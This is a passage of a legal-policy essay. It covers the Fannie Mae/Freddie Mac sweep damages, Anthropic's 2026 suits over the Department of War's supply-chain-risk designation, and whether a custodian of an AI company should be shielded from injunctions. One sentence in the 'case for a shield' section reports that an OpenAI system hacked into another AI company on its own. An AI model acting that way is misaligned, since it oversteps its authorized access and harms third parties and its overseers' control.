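The judgment is about half of one percent of the $151.2 billion, but that sum came out of the companies and does not measure the shareholders' loss. If the companies had kept it, the Treasury would still have had its veto over dividends, its first claim in a liquidation and its right to buy most of the common stock. The other shareholders had only a chance at what remained, and the $1.6 billion is the amount by which the market lowered the value of that chance in one day.

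The comparison is a fairer measure of deterrence. Even if the FHFA had foreseen the verdict in 2012, $812 million in damages would have been a weak reason to give up $151.2 billion for the Treasury. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac were also defendants, and any part of the judgment they pay comes from the assets their conservator is supposed to preserve, not from the officials who approved the sweep.

An early injunction could have kept the $130 billion paid out in 2013 in the companies while the courts considered the case. But the shareholders might not have obtained one even without section 4617(f), because a judge might not have considered their financial loss irreparable. Damages ought to work best for losses of that kind.

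The shareholders had other advantages too. They had a contract, their loss could be measured using stock prices, and the companies were profitable enough to pay in full. Creditors of a failed bank may instead receive a certificate worth a fraction of their claim. The lawsuit also led to a public trial about why the FHFA acted as it did, which the challenges to the agency's powers had not.

Most others who sued conservators and receivers could not have won damages this way. The groups that tried to save the Dr Pepper Building had lost no money and had no contract with the bank or the FDIC. The counties and environmental groups in the home-energy loan cases were not shareholders of Fannie Mae or Freddie Mac, so the companies owed them no duty of good faith under a stock contract. The only remedy that mattered to these plaintiffs was an injunction, which section 4617(f) and its counterpart for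 banks barred.

Even shareholders may be able to bring this claim only once. Ginsburg pointed out that it depended on the sweep being unprecedented. If the FHFA now sold new shares and later imposed another sweep, the buyers could not argue that it was unforeseeable. An investor who bought old shares after 2012 inherited a claim for an earlier breach, but a buyer of new shares would be making a new contract, knowing what the agency had done. Such buyers might still win if the FHFA did something worse than it did in 2012. Otherwise their main protection would be to pay less for the stock, which would raise the cost of capital, as Judge Brown predicted in her *Perry Capital* dissent.

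## Anthropic's 2026 lawsuit against the Department of War

In 2026 the AI company Anthropic sued the government and won an injunction 17 days later. The shareholders of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac had waited almost 14 years for an appeals court to uphold their damages, and no court ever stopped the profit sweep. Unlike in the shareholders' case, no anti-injunction clause protected the main defendant, the Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War. Without taking control of Anthropic, the Department had labeled the company a security risk, begun removing Anthropic's Claude models from its own systems, and told military contractors to stop dealing with the company. A second court ruled for the Department in a parallel challenge, so the outcome of ordinary judicial review depended heavily on how far judges deferred on national security.

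### The dispute over two uses of Claude

American defense and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. Anthropic's terms prohibited using it for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons kill without a human decision. In the fall of 2025, the Department of War asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its other restrictions but kept these two because it did not think Claude was safe for either purpose.

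On February 24, 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a "supply chain risk". Alternatively, he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly refused on February 26. The government then took three steps:

- On February 27, President Trump ordered every federal agency, in a social media post, to stop using Anthropic's technology. He allowed six months for agencies such as the Department to phase it out.
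- About an hour later, Hegseth posted that he was directing the Department to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk. He added that no contractor, supplier or partner of the military could "conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic".
- On March 3, Hegseth signed the formal designations. The Department's chief information officer soon ordered its offices to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

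The formal designations relied on two statutes, though neither post had cited any. Section 3252 of title 10 lets the Secretary exclude a supplier from national security computer systems to reduce the risk that "an adversary may sabotage" them. The government had never before applied that designation to an American company. Section 4713 of title 41, from a 2018 procurement law, gives a similar power. Challenges under section 4713 go directly to the D.C. Circuit, while Anthropic could take the rest of its case to an ordinary trial court. It filed both cases on March 9.

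### The injunction and the finding of retaliation

Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled on March 26, 27 days after the two posts. In her *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026), she found that Anthropic met the ordinary test for a preliminary injunction. She wrote that punishing a company for bringing public scrutiny to the government's contracting position is "classic illegal First Amendment ...". She put the order on hold for seven days so that the government could appeal, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Wins Court Order Pausing Trump Ban on AI Tool* (2026). The government appealed to the Ninth Circuit on April 2 but did not ask for an emergency stay.

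The injunction stopped the agencies from carrying out any of the three measures and restored the situation that existed before them. It did not require the Department to use Claude, and the Department could still lawfully switch to another supplier, as everyone agreed.

Lin issued her final ruling on August 27 in *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). She decided the case without a trial because she thought the important facts were undisputed. To prove retaliation, Anthropic had to show that it had engaged in protected speech, that the government's response would deter an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial motive for the response. The government could still win by proving that it would have responded the same way without the speech.

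Much of the evidence of motive came from the officials themselves. In his post, Hegseth accused Anthropic of "arrogance" and "sanctimonious rhetoric". The Department's entire justification for the designation was a four-page memorandum by Emil Michael, the under secretary who was negotiating with Anthropic, dated March 2, three days after Hegseth had announced the decision. Michael wrote that the risk had grown partly because Anthropic was behaving in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Other conduct was hard to reconcile with a fear of sabotage. Hegseth had threatened to compel Anthropic to supply Claude, and on March 4, the day after the designation, Michael emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal.

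Lin also ruled for Anthropic on due process, holding that without an emergency, the government had to give the company notice and a chance to respond before taking away its right to compete for federal work. She read section 3252 as covering covert sabotage, not open insistence on contract terms. Hegseth had asserted that less drastic measures were unavailable but had not discussed any. Michael had prepared the risk assessment, although the regulations assign that job to the under secretary for intelligence. The government conceded that no statute authorized the order to contractors.

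Anthropic lost its claim that the President's ban violated the separation of powers, and some claims against agencies that had taken no action or only interim steps. On the rest, Lin ruled that Anthropic was entitled to a declaration, the cancellation of the designation and of Hegseth's directive, and a permanent injunction. She refused to delay the injunction even for a week, because the government had complied with the preliminary one for five months without identifying any harm from it.

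### The government's case

The Department's basic position was that a supplier should not decide how the military fights. It also denied wanting to do what Anthropic feared. Spokesperson Sean Parnell said that it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which is illegal, or in autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. If so, the restrictions mainly gave a private company a say in military decisions.

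According to Michael, Anthropic's leaders said at a December 2025 meeting that the Department would have to call them in real time for permission to cross one of the company's limits. An Anthropic executive also questioned how the military had used Claude in an operation, although Amodei later confirmed that the company had no objection. A commander might reasonably not want to depend on such a supplier in a war.

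The government's lawyers argued that the case was about contract terms, not speech. They said the Department would have seen the same risk in a company that refused quietly, and would not have kept negotiating after Anthropic's public statements if it had wanted to punish the company for them. Lin thought the continued negotiations showed instead that officials were willing to make a deal once they had punished the company publicly. Her reading fits the evidence better, because Michael's memorandum listed Anthropic's public statements among the reasons for the designation.

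The government argued more generally that judicial review must be at its "most deferential" when the Department predicts which supplier might become dangerous. It said that such predictions require military and technical expertise, that the Department need not wait for sabotage before it acts, and that soldiers may be harmed if a judge wrongly keeps a risky supplier in place.

Lin accepted that courts owe deference on national security, but she quoted the Supreme Court's warning that national security does not justify "abdication of the judicial role". Her main difficulty was that the Department had abandoned its first prediction, Michael's March 17 warning that Anthropic might alter Claude or shut it off during an operation. Anthropic presented unrebutted evidence that it cannot see, change or shut down a model once the Department has installed it. The government then shifted its emphasis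 to the danger that a future version might contain a hidden flaw. Testing might not catch every such flaw, but the government conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other opaque AI model, which left only its distrust of Anthropic.

Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, defended the Department on behalf of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank allied with the administration. He agreed with Lin that national security "cannot become a phrase that ends judicial review", but thought she gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when an essential AI supplier reserves control over lawful military uses. That uncertainty is a good reason for the Department to drop Anthropic as a supplier, which Lin allowed, but a weaker justification for a ban that would have stopped the National Endowment for the Arts from using Claude to design its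 website.

### Why the D.C. Circuit ruled the other way

The D.C. Circuit (2026) was more deferential to the government, refusing on April 8 to suspend the section 4713 designation while it considered the case. The three judges did not decide whether the designation was lawful. They weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against "judicial management" of how the military obtains vital AI technology during a war. Amodei had written that the designation would not affect the "vast majority" of Anthropic's customers. The judges also saw no sign that the company had stopped speaking out.

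For the time being, Anthropic could work with other federal agencies but not with the Department of War, according to MeriTalk. Military contractors could use Claude, but not in their work for the Department.

On September 25 the same panel upheld the designation 2–1. Judge Gregory Katsas concluded that Hegseth "did not transgress any limits on his authority" under the 2018 law or the Constitution, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Katsas reasoned that balancing the risks of a new technology was the Secretary's responsibility. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented.

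The two courts were partly deciding different things. Lin reviewed a government-wide ban and an order to contractors that reached far beyond military systems. The D.C. Circuit reviewed only what the Department may exclude from its own supply chain, where the Department's claim to deference is strongest. Lin also relied on the word "adversary" in section 3252, while the D.C. Circuit interpreted section 4713. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) reports Anthropic's complaint that the D.C. Circuit's reading gives the Secretary power without "any evidence of hostility or bad motive".

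These differences do not fully explain the conflicting rulings. Hegseth made both designations of Anthropic on the same day, and the D.C. Circuit rejected constitutional objections much like those Lin accepted. The judges disagreed on those objections because they differed over how far to trust the Department's explanation.

On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. The case was still open in mid-November. *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) predicted that the full court would probably rehear the case, because it had reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018. The Ninth Circuit appeal concerns only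 the preliminary injunction, and both sides had agreed to pause the appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled. It is unclear whether the government has appealed Lin's August judgment.

Before the April ruling, the government had also suggested that the review provision for section 4713 barred the D.C. Circuit from granting a stay. If so, the provision is a partial anti-injunction clause, which blocks early orders but still allows a final ruling. The judges did not need to decide the question because they refused the stay anyway. A final ruling alone can come too late to prevent the harm. Even on an accelerated schedule, the D.C. Circuit ruled 206 days after the designation, after the 180 days for removing Claude had run out.

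### If section 4617(f) had protected the Department

Section 4617(f) affected one small part of the California case. The FHFA was among the agencies that announced they would stop using Claude, and the government argued that no court could enjoin the agency's director as conservator of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. Anthropic did not respond to this. Lin therefore applied the permanent injunction to the FHFA itself but exempted its actions as conservator.

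If the Department had been Anthropic's custodian, with the same protection from injunctions, its order to contractors would have been the easiest of these measures to challenge. No statute authorized the order, so the Department would have been exceeding its powers, and under *Collins* a judge could have enjoined the order as quickly as Lin did. But a custodian would hardly have needed the order, because it could have made Anthropic stop selling to those contractors.

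The clause would have barred most of the statutory objections to the designation. Ignoring less drastic measures, or using a risk assessment from the wrong official, is a misuse of a power that the agency has, like the RTC's alleged unfairness to bidders in *Ward*. The claim that the Department's reasons were a pretext would also have failed as a statutory claim, because the D.C. Circuit held in *Perry Capital* that motives do not affect whether a conservator has a power. Anthropic's best argument would have been that it was not a supply chain risk, so the Department had no power to exclude it. A judge would have had to consider that argument before dismissing the case, but would probably have rejected it if they described the power as broadly as the court did in *Gross*.

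A court could still have heard the claims of retaliation and denial of due process, because section 4617(f) does not mention the Constitution and *Webster v. Doe* requires Congress to be clear when it bars constitutional claims. It is less certain that the court could have issued an injunction, because the Fifth Circuit refused to grant one to the *Collins* shareholders in 2023. But retaliation, unlike the defect in *Collins*, would have made the agency's action itself unconstitutional, which is a better basis for an injunction. The due process claim would have been weaker, since *Fahey* let the government seize a savings association before holding a hearing.

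A conservator under section 4617 also acquires the company's rights. If a law on AI companies had copied that provision too, the Department, as conservator, might have controlled Anthropic's claims against it. Amodei could have sued over retaliation for his own speech, but the canceled contracts belonged to the company.

Lin could probably still have enjoined the other agencies from following the President's ban. In *Perry Capital*, the clause protected the Treasury because canceling its agreement would also have canceled the conservator's. An order letting the State Department use Claude again would not have canceled any such agreement.

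If the clause had applied, the judge could not have canceled the designation on statutory grounds. She probably could not have declared it unlawful on those grounds either, if she had followed the D.C. Circuit's view in the Dr Pepper case that such a declaration has nearly the same effect as an injunction. In Washington, the clause would have changed the reasoning but not the result, because the Department kept its designation there without such a clause.

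Damages would have covered little of Anthropic's losses. The D.C. Circuit treated the company's financial losses as irreparable because it saw no way for Anthropic to recover them. The government pointed out that the company could sue for breach of contract, but Anthropic's largest known agreement with the Department was worth at most $200 million. Anthropic estimated that the three measures together could reduce its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars.

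## Shielding the custodian of an AI company from injunctions

Anthropic kept control of its business throughout its dispute with the Department of War, so it could go to court within days. A government that feared what a company was about to build might instead take over the company and stop the work. No federal statute creates a custodian for that purpose, but Congress could pass one and copy section 4617(f) into it, changing only the agency's name.

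Suppose Congress also copied the surrounding provisions. The custodian takes over the company's rights and can transfer its assets and repudiate its contracts, and the company has 30 days to sue for the custodian's removal. On the first day, the custodian stops a training run, the long computation that produces a new AI model. It also locks the model weights, the numbers learned in training, which anyone with a copy could use to run the model. No court has considered such a law, so the outcomes below are inferences from the bank and mortgage cases.

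### The company

The company's directors could file the removal suit, as Franklin's did. The judge would probably read the custodian's file, ask whether a reasonable official could have reached the same conclusion, and defer on any forecast, and the danger from an unfinished model is almost entirely a forecast. A company that won would get its business back, but it could not restart the training run while it waited for a ruling. Franklin waited almost seven months for its first ruling, and an AI company's rivals could release new models in that time.

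The company could ask for an injunction if the custodian exceeded its powers, but stopping a training run would be the custodian's most obvious power. A retaliation claim would be more promising, as in Anthropic's case, but executives might have to bring it themselves if the custodian controlled the company's claims.

The owners would have a better claim to compensation than Franklin's owners had, since they never accepted the risk of seizure in return for deposit insurance. Two cases arising from the Second World War suggest that their claim would also depend on whether the government took possession of the company. The government took possession of coal mines to keep them working during a strike, and in *United States v. Pewee Coal* (1951) the Supreme Court made it pay for an owner's losses. The government also ordered gold mines to close so that miners and equipment could go to more useful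 work. In *United States v. Central Eureka Mining* (1958) the Court awarded those owners nothing, because the government had never taken possession. A custodian takes possession, so the coal case is closer, though an order that only told the company to stop would look more like the closure of the gold mines.

### The cloud provider and the customers

Suppose a cloud provider, which rents out computers in data centers, has a three-year contract with the company. The provider could not get a court order making the custodian keep using its computers, for the same reason Volges could not make the RTC sell him the mortgages. During the first 45 days of the custodianship, Section 4617 would also bar the provider from ending the contract without the custodian's consent.

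If the custodian repudiated the contract, the provider could claim money for its direct losses but not for lost profits. Payment would come from the company's assets, and the custodian might have stopped the business that brought in revenue. Anthropic had about $895 billion in future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026). A custodian that repudiated one percent of those commitments could face claims of up to $9 billion.

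The provider could probably get an injunction if the custodian ordered it to shut down machines that other customers were renting. Such an order would exceed the custodian's powers, which cover only the seized company and its property.

Customers would have less to claim. A software firm whose product runs on the company's model might recover prepaid fees, but service contracts usually limit liability for anything more. The firm could not get an order restoring service, because obeying it would require the custodian to unlock the weights.

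Customers already face this risk without a custodian. In June 2026 the government imposed export controls on two new Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic shut off access to both on a Friday night, as Masnick recounted on the technology blog Techdirt. The main export control statute exempts decisions made under it from review under the Administrative Procedure Act. Customers would therefore have had few grounds to challenge the controls, even though no anti-injunction clause applied.

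### Citizens who suspect secret training

Suppose an employee reveals that the custodian has secretly restarted the training run, and a group of citizens sues to stop it. A federal court would first ask whether they had standing. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), lawyers, journalists and human rights groups challenged a secret surveillance program. The Supreme Court dismissed the suit because the plaintiffs could not show that the government was about to intercept their communications. People who fear a dangerous model would have to prove both that the training was happening and that it threatened them in particular.

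Plaintiffs would also have trouble getting evidence. Judicial Watch asked the FHFA for Fannie Mae's and Freddie Mac's records of political donations. In *Judicial Watch v. Federal Housing Finance Agency* (2011), the D.C. Circuit held that the Freedom of Information Act did not cover the records, because nobody at the agency had read or relied on them. For the same reason, the Act might not cover an AI company's training logs if only the company's engineers had read them.

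Even citizens with standing and proof would probably lose. The copied statute lets the custodian operate the company, and an AI company operates by training models, so the custodian would have stayed within its powers even though it broke a public promise.

### A clause that also protects development

Section 4617(f) protects a custodian's "powers or functions" whatever their purpose, so it would cover a custodian that stopped a training run, finished it, or doubled the number of chips to finish it sooner.

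The surrounding provisions would even favor development. An AI company's most valuable asset may be the model it is training, and it needs new models to keep its customers and pay for its computers. A custodian charged with preserving the company would therefore have a reason to finish the training run. It could also cite the words "or the Agency" to argue that a more capable model served the public by keeping the United States ahead of China, and *Collins* leaves a judge little room to disagree. If the agency also regulated AI companies, it could act in whichever role courts could not review, as the FHFA did in the home-energy loan cases.

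A lawsuit filed on November 12, 2026 takes the opposite approach and asks a court to order the halt. Public Citizen and three other nonprofits brought the suit in San Francisco Superior Court, as Public Citizen announced in *Coalition of Nonprofits Files Landmark Lawsuit to Stop Development of Advanced AI* (2026). Swenson's *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026) reports that they want a judge to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business from developing or deploying new models. The complaint relies on California's Unfair Competition Law, which allows injunctions against unlawful or unfair business practices. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) reports that the complaint names five such practices, including the development of superintelligence and recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help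 to build better ones. No defendant had responded by November 13.

The nonprofits face serious obstacles. Private plaintiffs under the California law must have lost money or property, and a judge would have to find the work illegal even though no statute specifically forbids it. But the nonprofits can ask for the injunction, because private managers run all five companies.

If a federal custodian took over an AI company, the "no court" clause would apply to the court in San Francisco. As the Colonial Bank case showed, the clause applies from the day of the takeover, even if a judge has already issued a valid order. If the nonprofits won an order halting OpenAI's work, a government that wanted the work to continue could appoint a custodian and resume it. OpenAI's board could even agree to the takeover, since a board's consent is sufficient grounds for one under the existing statutes.

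### How far an injunction reaches after *Trump v. CASA*

The Supreme Court recently limited the injunctions a single federal judge can issue, which might seem to make a shield less necessary. *Trump v. CASA*, decided on June 27, 2025, arose from an executive order denying citizenship to some children born in the United States. Three district judges had blocked the order nationwide. The justices held, six to three, that federal judges probably lack the power to issue such universal injunctions. Justice Amy Coney Barrett wrote that an injunction may give the plaintiffs complete relief but should go no further.

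If a customer sued, this limit would help the custodian, because a judge could order the custodian to restore service only to that customer, not to everyone who had lost service. The custodian would still have to unlock the weights to comply.

*CASA* would not help the custodian against an injunction sought by the company. A training run is either going or stopped, so complete relief for the company would mean restarting it, despite whatever danger it posed to everyone else. Barrett gave a similar example, in which an order to turn off loud music for one neighbor also makes the street quiet for everyone else.

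The decision still allows plaintiffs to bring class actions, and the justices did not decide whether a court may set aside an agency's action for everyone under the Administrative Procedure Act. The ruling also does not limit a state judge hearing the nonprofits' suit, because it interprets the powers that Congress gave federal courts in 1789.

### The case for a shield

Without a bar on injunctions, one provisional order could allow dangerous work to restart before any appeal. The company would choose where to sue, and a single judge could grant a temporary restraining order after a day or two of argument. If the company then finished a training run, or someone copied the model's weights to a server abroad, a reversal on appeal could not undo it. The mistaken injunction in the Colonial Bank case lasted 230 days. A wrongful halt would also be costly, but the government could at least compensate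 the company.

Judges are also poorly placed to assess the danger quickly. The evidence would be tests on an unreleased model, which few people understand, many of whom would work for the company. To weigh the public interest, as *Winter* requires, the judge would have to estimate within days how likely an unfinished model is to cause serious harm. Swenson reported that one of OpenAI's systems hacked into another AI company on its own in July 2026. The incident shows that the danger is real, but a judge could not infer from it how likely the next model was to do something worse.

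Appeals courts can act quickly too, which weakens the argument about timing. In Franklin's case, the RTC still had control of the business when the Tenth Circuit suspended the order to return it. But a company needs only one judge to rule for it, and the government cannot count on an appeals court to act before the weights are removed.

The custodian of an AI company needs less protection from injunctions than a bank's receiver does. A failed bank loses customers and value while a court deliberates, so its receiver needs freedom to act for months. An AI company's model weights, once locked, do not become more dangerous while a judge hears evidence. The custodian therefore has a strong reason to want protection from early orders, but much less reason to want it from a final ruling after a full hearing.

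### The case against a shield

A custodian will sometimes be wrong, and a shield from injunctions would prevent courts from ordering it to reverse its mistakes. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $17 billion, according to Fortune's report on its securities filing, or about $185 million a day. Mistakenly halting all of its sales for 30 days would cost about $5.5 billion in revenue, almost seven times the judgment that the shareholders of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac won.

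A halt that affected only training would cost much less at first, because customers would go on using the existing models. *AI: Dario's "Pacing 2.0"* (Parekh, 2026) reported that Anthropic had voluntarily accepted a longer delay, postponing the start of its next model's training by at least six weeks, from November to January. Sales would stop only if the lock on the weights also kept the company from running models it already sold. The lost profit would also be smaller than the lost revenue, although the company would still owe most of its computing bills. But the $5.5 billion leaves out the loss of customers who switched to a rival for good, and customers' own losses.

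The same figure shows why someone might accept these mistakes. If a wrongly restarted run would cause $1 trillion in damage, preventing one would be worth about 180 mistaken halts. If only one wrongly restarted run in a hundred would do that damage, the number falls to fewer than two. The case for a shield therefore depends heavily on how likely such damage is, which nobody can yet estimate well.

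A custodian could also abuse its powers. If it had the retaliatory motive that Lin found in Anthropic's case, it could stop all of a company's sales, and under *Perry Capital* that motive would not matter to a statutory claim. The power to transfer assets without the owners' consent is also more dangerous here than in banking. The FDIC uses it to move deposits and loans to a sound bank, but an AI custodian could use it to give the weights of a very capable model to a favored rival or to the military. A court could later order the weights returned, but it could not be sure that no copy remained.

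Courts already defer to the government in emergencies, so it often prevails even without a clause barring injunctions, as the Navy eventually did in *Winter* and the Department of War did in the D.C. Circuit. When courts do rule against the government, they can act quickly. President Truman seized most of the country's steel mills on April 8, 1952, to prevent a strike during the Korean War. A district judge enjoined the seizure on April 30, and an appeals court suspended the injunction the same day. On June 2, in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*, the Supreme Court ruled that Truman had no power to take the mills. The government held the mills for the 55 days between the seizure and the ruling, and the companies then got them back.

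*Youngstown* is good evidence that ordinary review can correct an unlawful seizure without interrupting it too early. But the appeals court suspended the injunction by only five votes to four. If one of the five had voted the other way, the companies would have had their mills back before the Supreme Court heard the case. The government could have tolerated that result more easily for steel mills than for an AI model it believed to be dangerous.

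### The 2026 bills and Amodei's plan

As published accounts describe them, none of the four main AI bills of late 2026 would put a custodian in charge of a company or limit what courts may do. Three of them would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, according to Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*:

- The FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. The original version, from July 2026, relied on audits, risk frameworks and incident reports, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).
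- The MONITOR Act requires the government's approval before a company releases an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, places government evaluators inside AI companies and lets the government limit how fast a model's capabilities grow. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency halting orders almost immediately, while most of the other measures would wait 18 months.

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would go further, with a permanent ban on superintelligence and a Cabinet-level department to police the industry (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*).

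The SAFE AI Act's halting orders come closest to what the imagined custodian would do on its first day. But a halting order leaves the company's managers in place, free to challenge it. Unless the final text provides otherwise, a judge could enjoin the order under the ordinary test, so a single provisional ruling could block the bill's fastest power. A halting order could cost the government less, however, because it does not take possession of anything and so would give owners a weaker claim to compensation.

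The MONITOR Act's approval requirement reduces the problem of injunctions even without a statutory shield against them. A company without approval cannot release its model, and a judge who found the refusal unlawful would usually send the application back to the agency instead of granting approval. But the requirement applies only at release, so it does not prevent a dangerous training run inside the company.

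In November, Anthropic's chief executive set out his own plan in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), which opposes a general pause and proposes five principles for legislation, including outside testing and evaluators inside the companies. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Pacing 2.0*, explains that the government could block an internal training run as well as a release, through a defined administrative process meant to prevent arbitrary or secretive decisions. He compares the evaluators to the examiners whom bank supervisors place inside banks. The plan resembles bank supervision, but in these accounts it has no equivalent of the bank conservator and no anti-injunction clause.

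When Amodei discusses the courts, he wants to preserve their role. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes him as writing that AI regulation "should not weaken" existing tort liability. Anthropic (2026) had argued in June that obeying federal rules should not make a company immune from state-law claims. Both statements concern lawsuits against AI companies and do not address whether a company could stop the government in court.

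### Drafting a narrower clause

Congress could protect a halt with a much narrower bar than section 4617(f), one that blocks injunctions only against orders to stop work or secure the weights and leaves everything else the custodian does open to ordinary review. Mine safety law has a similar one-way power. A federal inspector who finds an imminent danger can order people out of the affected part of a mine at once, and the operator must then ask a review commission to lift the order. This option best addresses the risk that the clause would protect development. Its weakness is the word "secure", which a custodian could stretch to include moving the weights to a military server or running the model to test it. A definition could limit the word to keeping the weights where they are and preventing anyone from copying or using them. The option would still protect a halt that the custodian ordered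 as punishment.

A hearing within 24 hours, as in the Dodd-Frank Act, would let a judge examine the case before the takeover. One day is too short to understand tests on an unreleased model, and advance notice would give an insider time to copy the weights. A hearing soon after the halt would avoid both problems. Its deadline could follow the federal rule on temporary restraining orders, under which an order that a judge issues without hearing the other side expires after 14 days unless the judge extends it or the other side agrees to more time.

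The protection could also expire after a fixed period, when judges would regain their usual powers. Parekh reports that Amodei's plan would make companies wait 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps to build the next one. A similar period would give a court time to hear evidence. Under the National Emergencies Act, a declared emergency ends after a year unless the President renews it, but successive presidents have renewed the 1979 emergency over Iran for more than four decades. Congress could require a new vote for each extension of the protection. Expiry also would not reverse what a custodian had already done. The profit sweep, for example, rested on agreements that the Treasury had made before its authority to buy stock expired.

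An AI law could limit the clause without changing its words by giving the custodian narrow powers. Under the reasoning of *Coit*, if the law gave the custodian no power to train models, sell assets or transfer weights, a judge could enjoin it from doing any of those things. But *Gross* and *Ward* show how readily courts treat a limit as advice about how to use a broad power. The safest drafting would state that the custodian "has no power" to take the listed actions, and would leave out the words "or the Agency". The custodian might then lack a power it turned out to need, such as retraining a model to remove a dangerous ability.

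An express exception for constitutional claims would settle whether the bar covers them, which *Webster v. Doe* leaves courts to infer. Congress wrote such an exception into immigration law in 2005, when it preserved review of "constitutional claims or questions of law" in many deportation cases. The exception would also have to state that a court may issue an injunction, because the *Collins* shareholders won their constitutional argument and still got no order. Companies would then present every complaint as a constitutional one, and a single judge could again restart the work. Congress could assign these claims to a panel of three judges, as it does for constitutional challenges to congressional districts.

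Guaranteed compensation would make up for some of the protection the company loses. In 1973 Congress required bankrupt railroads in the Northeast and Midwest to transfer lines to a new company, Conrail. In the *Regional Rail Reorganization Act Cases* (1974), the Supreme Court upheld the plan partly because the owners could sue the United States for any shortfall in compensation. For an AI company, a court could calculate lost sales but would struggle to value a lost lead over rivals. A possible bill of $5.5 billion a month might also make a custodian too cautious to act on incomplete evidence. If the money came from general tax revenue instead of the agency's budget, the custodian would be less cautious, but compensation would also do less to discourage abuse. Paying the owners would also not help citizens who wanted the training to stop.

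An inspector general, an official who investigates an agency from inside, could help those citizens by reading the training logs they cannot get. The Recovery Act created such an office for the FHFA. Inspectors general can report what they find, but they cannot order an agency to stop, and the President can remove them. In January 2025 President Trump dismissed about 17 of them without giving Congress the notice that the law requires. A federal judge found the dismissals unlawful that September but did not reinstate anyone. Congress could let an AI custodian's inspector general ask a court to stop unauthorized training, by extending the exception that already lets the FHFA's Director ask a court to act. But a judge might doubt that one executive official can sue another.
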